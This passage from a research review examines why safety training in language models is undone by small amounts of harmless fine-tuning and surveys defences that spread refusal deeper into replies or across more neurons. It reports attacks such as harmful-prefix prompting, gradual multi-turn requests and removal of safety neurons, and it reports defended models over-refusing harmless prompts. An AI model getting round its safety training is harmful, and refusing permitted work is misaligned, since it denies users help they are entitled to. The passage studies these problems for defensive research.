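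Suppose harmless training has the loss −u − us, where u is an ordinary weight, s is a weight that safety depends on, and both start at 0. At first, training increases only u, but s grows at a rate equal to u, so it soon starts to increase too. After a short time t, u is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to s², it grows with t⁴, so it is almost invisible at first but increases 16-fold when the training time doubles.

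Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early in training. Their proof assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned and that training bends towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure the bending in real models because that would take too much computation. Their experiments measured how much the final change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions, for seven datasets and two models. When training could change all the weights, more overlap generally meant more harmful answers, but with low-rank adapters there was no clear relationship. A large overlap can arise with or without bending, so these experiments do not test the t⁴ law.

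Springer and colleagues describe the aligned model as sharply curved, while Guo and colleagues found it unusually flat. Both found that the curvature is concentrated in few directions. But the predicted damage is proportional to the size of the curvature, so a flatter model should lose its safety more slowly at first.

### What an easy loss can show

If a harmful ability returns after a little harmless training, the model must have kept most of it, since 100 ordinary instructions cannot teach chemistry or fraud. Like the earlier retraining experiments on wrappers, this is evidence against erasure, but it does not show whether the ability was kept behind a mask or in some other way.

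Safety training might mask, gate or reweight what the base model learned, or it might build a small new circuit, a few connections that compute something the base model did not. Later training could disrupt those connections without changing anything else, so easily lost safety does not show which of these happened. Shallow safety does not show this either, because a change in the first tokens of a response can come from a few weights or many, and a fixed mask can have its only visible effect on those tokens.

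| Description | What shallowness would mean | What harmless training would undo | What would favour this description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | The selected part starts refusals, and the base model's habits finish them | The suppression of the other weights | A mask on the frozen base model reproduces the aligned model's refusals on new kinds of harm, and the same search fails on control networks |
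| Gate | The gate acts mainly where a reply begins | The link from detecting harm to refusing | Repairing that link alone restores refusal, with other abilities unchanged throughout |
| Reweighting of answers or characters | The opening settles which kind of answer follows | The raised probability of refusals, or of a careful character | One simple reward, or one change of character, predicts the changes on prompts outside the training data |
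| Small new circuit | The circuit affects only the opening | The new connections | The base model lacks these connections and needs far more examples to learn refusal than the eroded model needs to regain it |
| Reorganisation | Nothing in particular, since output can stay the same while components change jobs | Perhaps only the refusals, leaving the new division of labour in place | Removing the same kind of component has different effects in the base and aligned models, even when neither can refuse |

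The observations in the last column are harder to collect than success rates. Zhang and colleagues restored refusal without changing any weights, which is part of the evidence for a gate, but their method did not locate the link. Orgad and colleagues found evidence for reorganisation when deleting a few weights removed harmful answers much more cleanly from some aligned models than from their base models. No result discussed here passes the test for a mask.

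The comparison in the row on new circuits would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could first give a base model ordinary instruction training, so that it differed from an eroded aligned model only in safety training, and then train both on the same few safety examples. If both learned to refuse equally fast, the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues found would show only that refusal is easy to learn. If the base model needed many more examples, the eroded model must have kept something that safety training had added.

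### Safety that reaches further into the reply

Different training can make safety deeper. Qi and colleagues proposed the simplest method, which uses examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in total, a staged form of DPO lowered the probability of unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has little effect, the reduction was still 2.7 times as large.

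Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways, each time mixing in ordinary instructions. In the last version, they placed each refusal after some harmful text, choosing from 32 random positions the one where the model was most likely to continue that text. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Refusals used in training | Harmful output after an interrupted refusal | Harmful output after a harmful opening |
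|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Refusals after harmful text at the worst position | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

Training on ordinary refusals left the model at least as vulnerable late in a reply as at the start. The other two kinds of example contain a turn that the model did not predict, which gives it something to learn at that point. This supports the idea that shallowness depends on what the training examples contain, not just on a token's position in the reply.

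Training can also make an early decision more robust without spreading safety over the whole reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then answer. The change from training extended across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. On conversations that approach a harmful request gradually, the average share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to over 90%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 10.0% to at least 20.4%. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the answer was safe every time, even before this training.

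*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) went further by rewarding safe reasoning as well as safe answers. A short round of SFT taught reasoning models to assess requests in writing. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for identifying harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. To protect other abilities, the method removed the part of each safety update that would directly worsen performance on ordinary reasoning tasks.

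The divergence from the original reasoning model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. The original model had already been through post-training, so the curve is not directly comparable with the one by Qi and colleagues. Some of the divergence may reflect a new style of written reasoning rather than a greater ability to stop a harmful answer. Still, the change extended well beyond an opening phrase.

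The method worked on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. But the safer model also refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests of over-refusal, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered scores on two of the safety tests by about three points.

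### Refusal without its main neurons

Training can also make refusal less dependent on a few neurons. While training a model to refuse, *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) used a mask to switch off the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, so the model could improve only by using the rest of the network. On harmless prompts, all neurons stayed on and the model learned to match the answers of an unchanged copy of itself.

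After training, Ying and colleagues searched each model again for its safety neurons and removed those they found. Across ten models, removing safety neurons led to between 80 and 279 harmful answers per model to 313 prompts before the defence, and between 1 and 44 after it. A second method of finding and removing neurons also became much less effective. The defence's effect on other abilities varied. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 73.6% to 79.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fell from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma-7B-Instruct.

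The choice of mask was essential. In three models, the full method left 2 to 7 harmful answers, against 120 to 225 without a mask and 103 to 217 with a random mask of the same size. Without the training on harmless answers, the models almost never gave harmful answers, but 27 to 73 of 100 replies to mathematics problems contained refusal phrases.

Refusal can therefore move to other neurons when training requires it, so the small set that earlier searches found in aligned models seems to reflect how those models learned to refuse. The base model may have contained several mechanisms for refusal, or the masked training may have built a new one. Comparing how quickly base models learn to refuse with different sets of neurons switched off could help distinguish these possibilities. Ying and colleagues tested only the removal of neurons, so it is unknown whether the more widely spread refusals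 would survive further training on harmless text.
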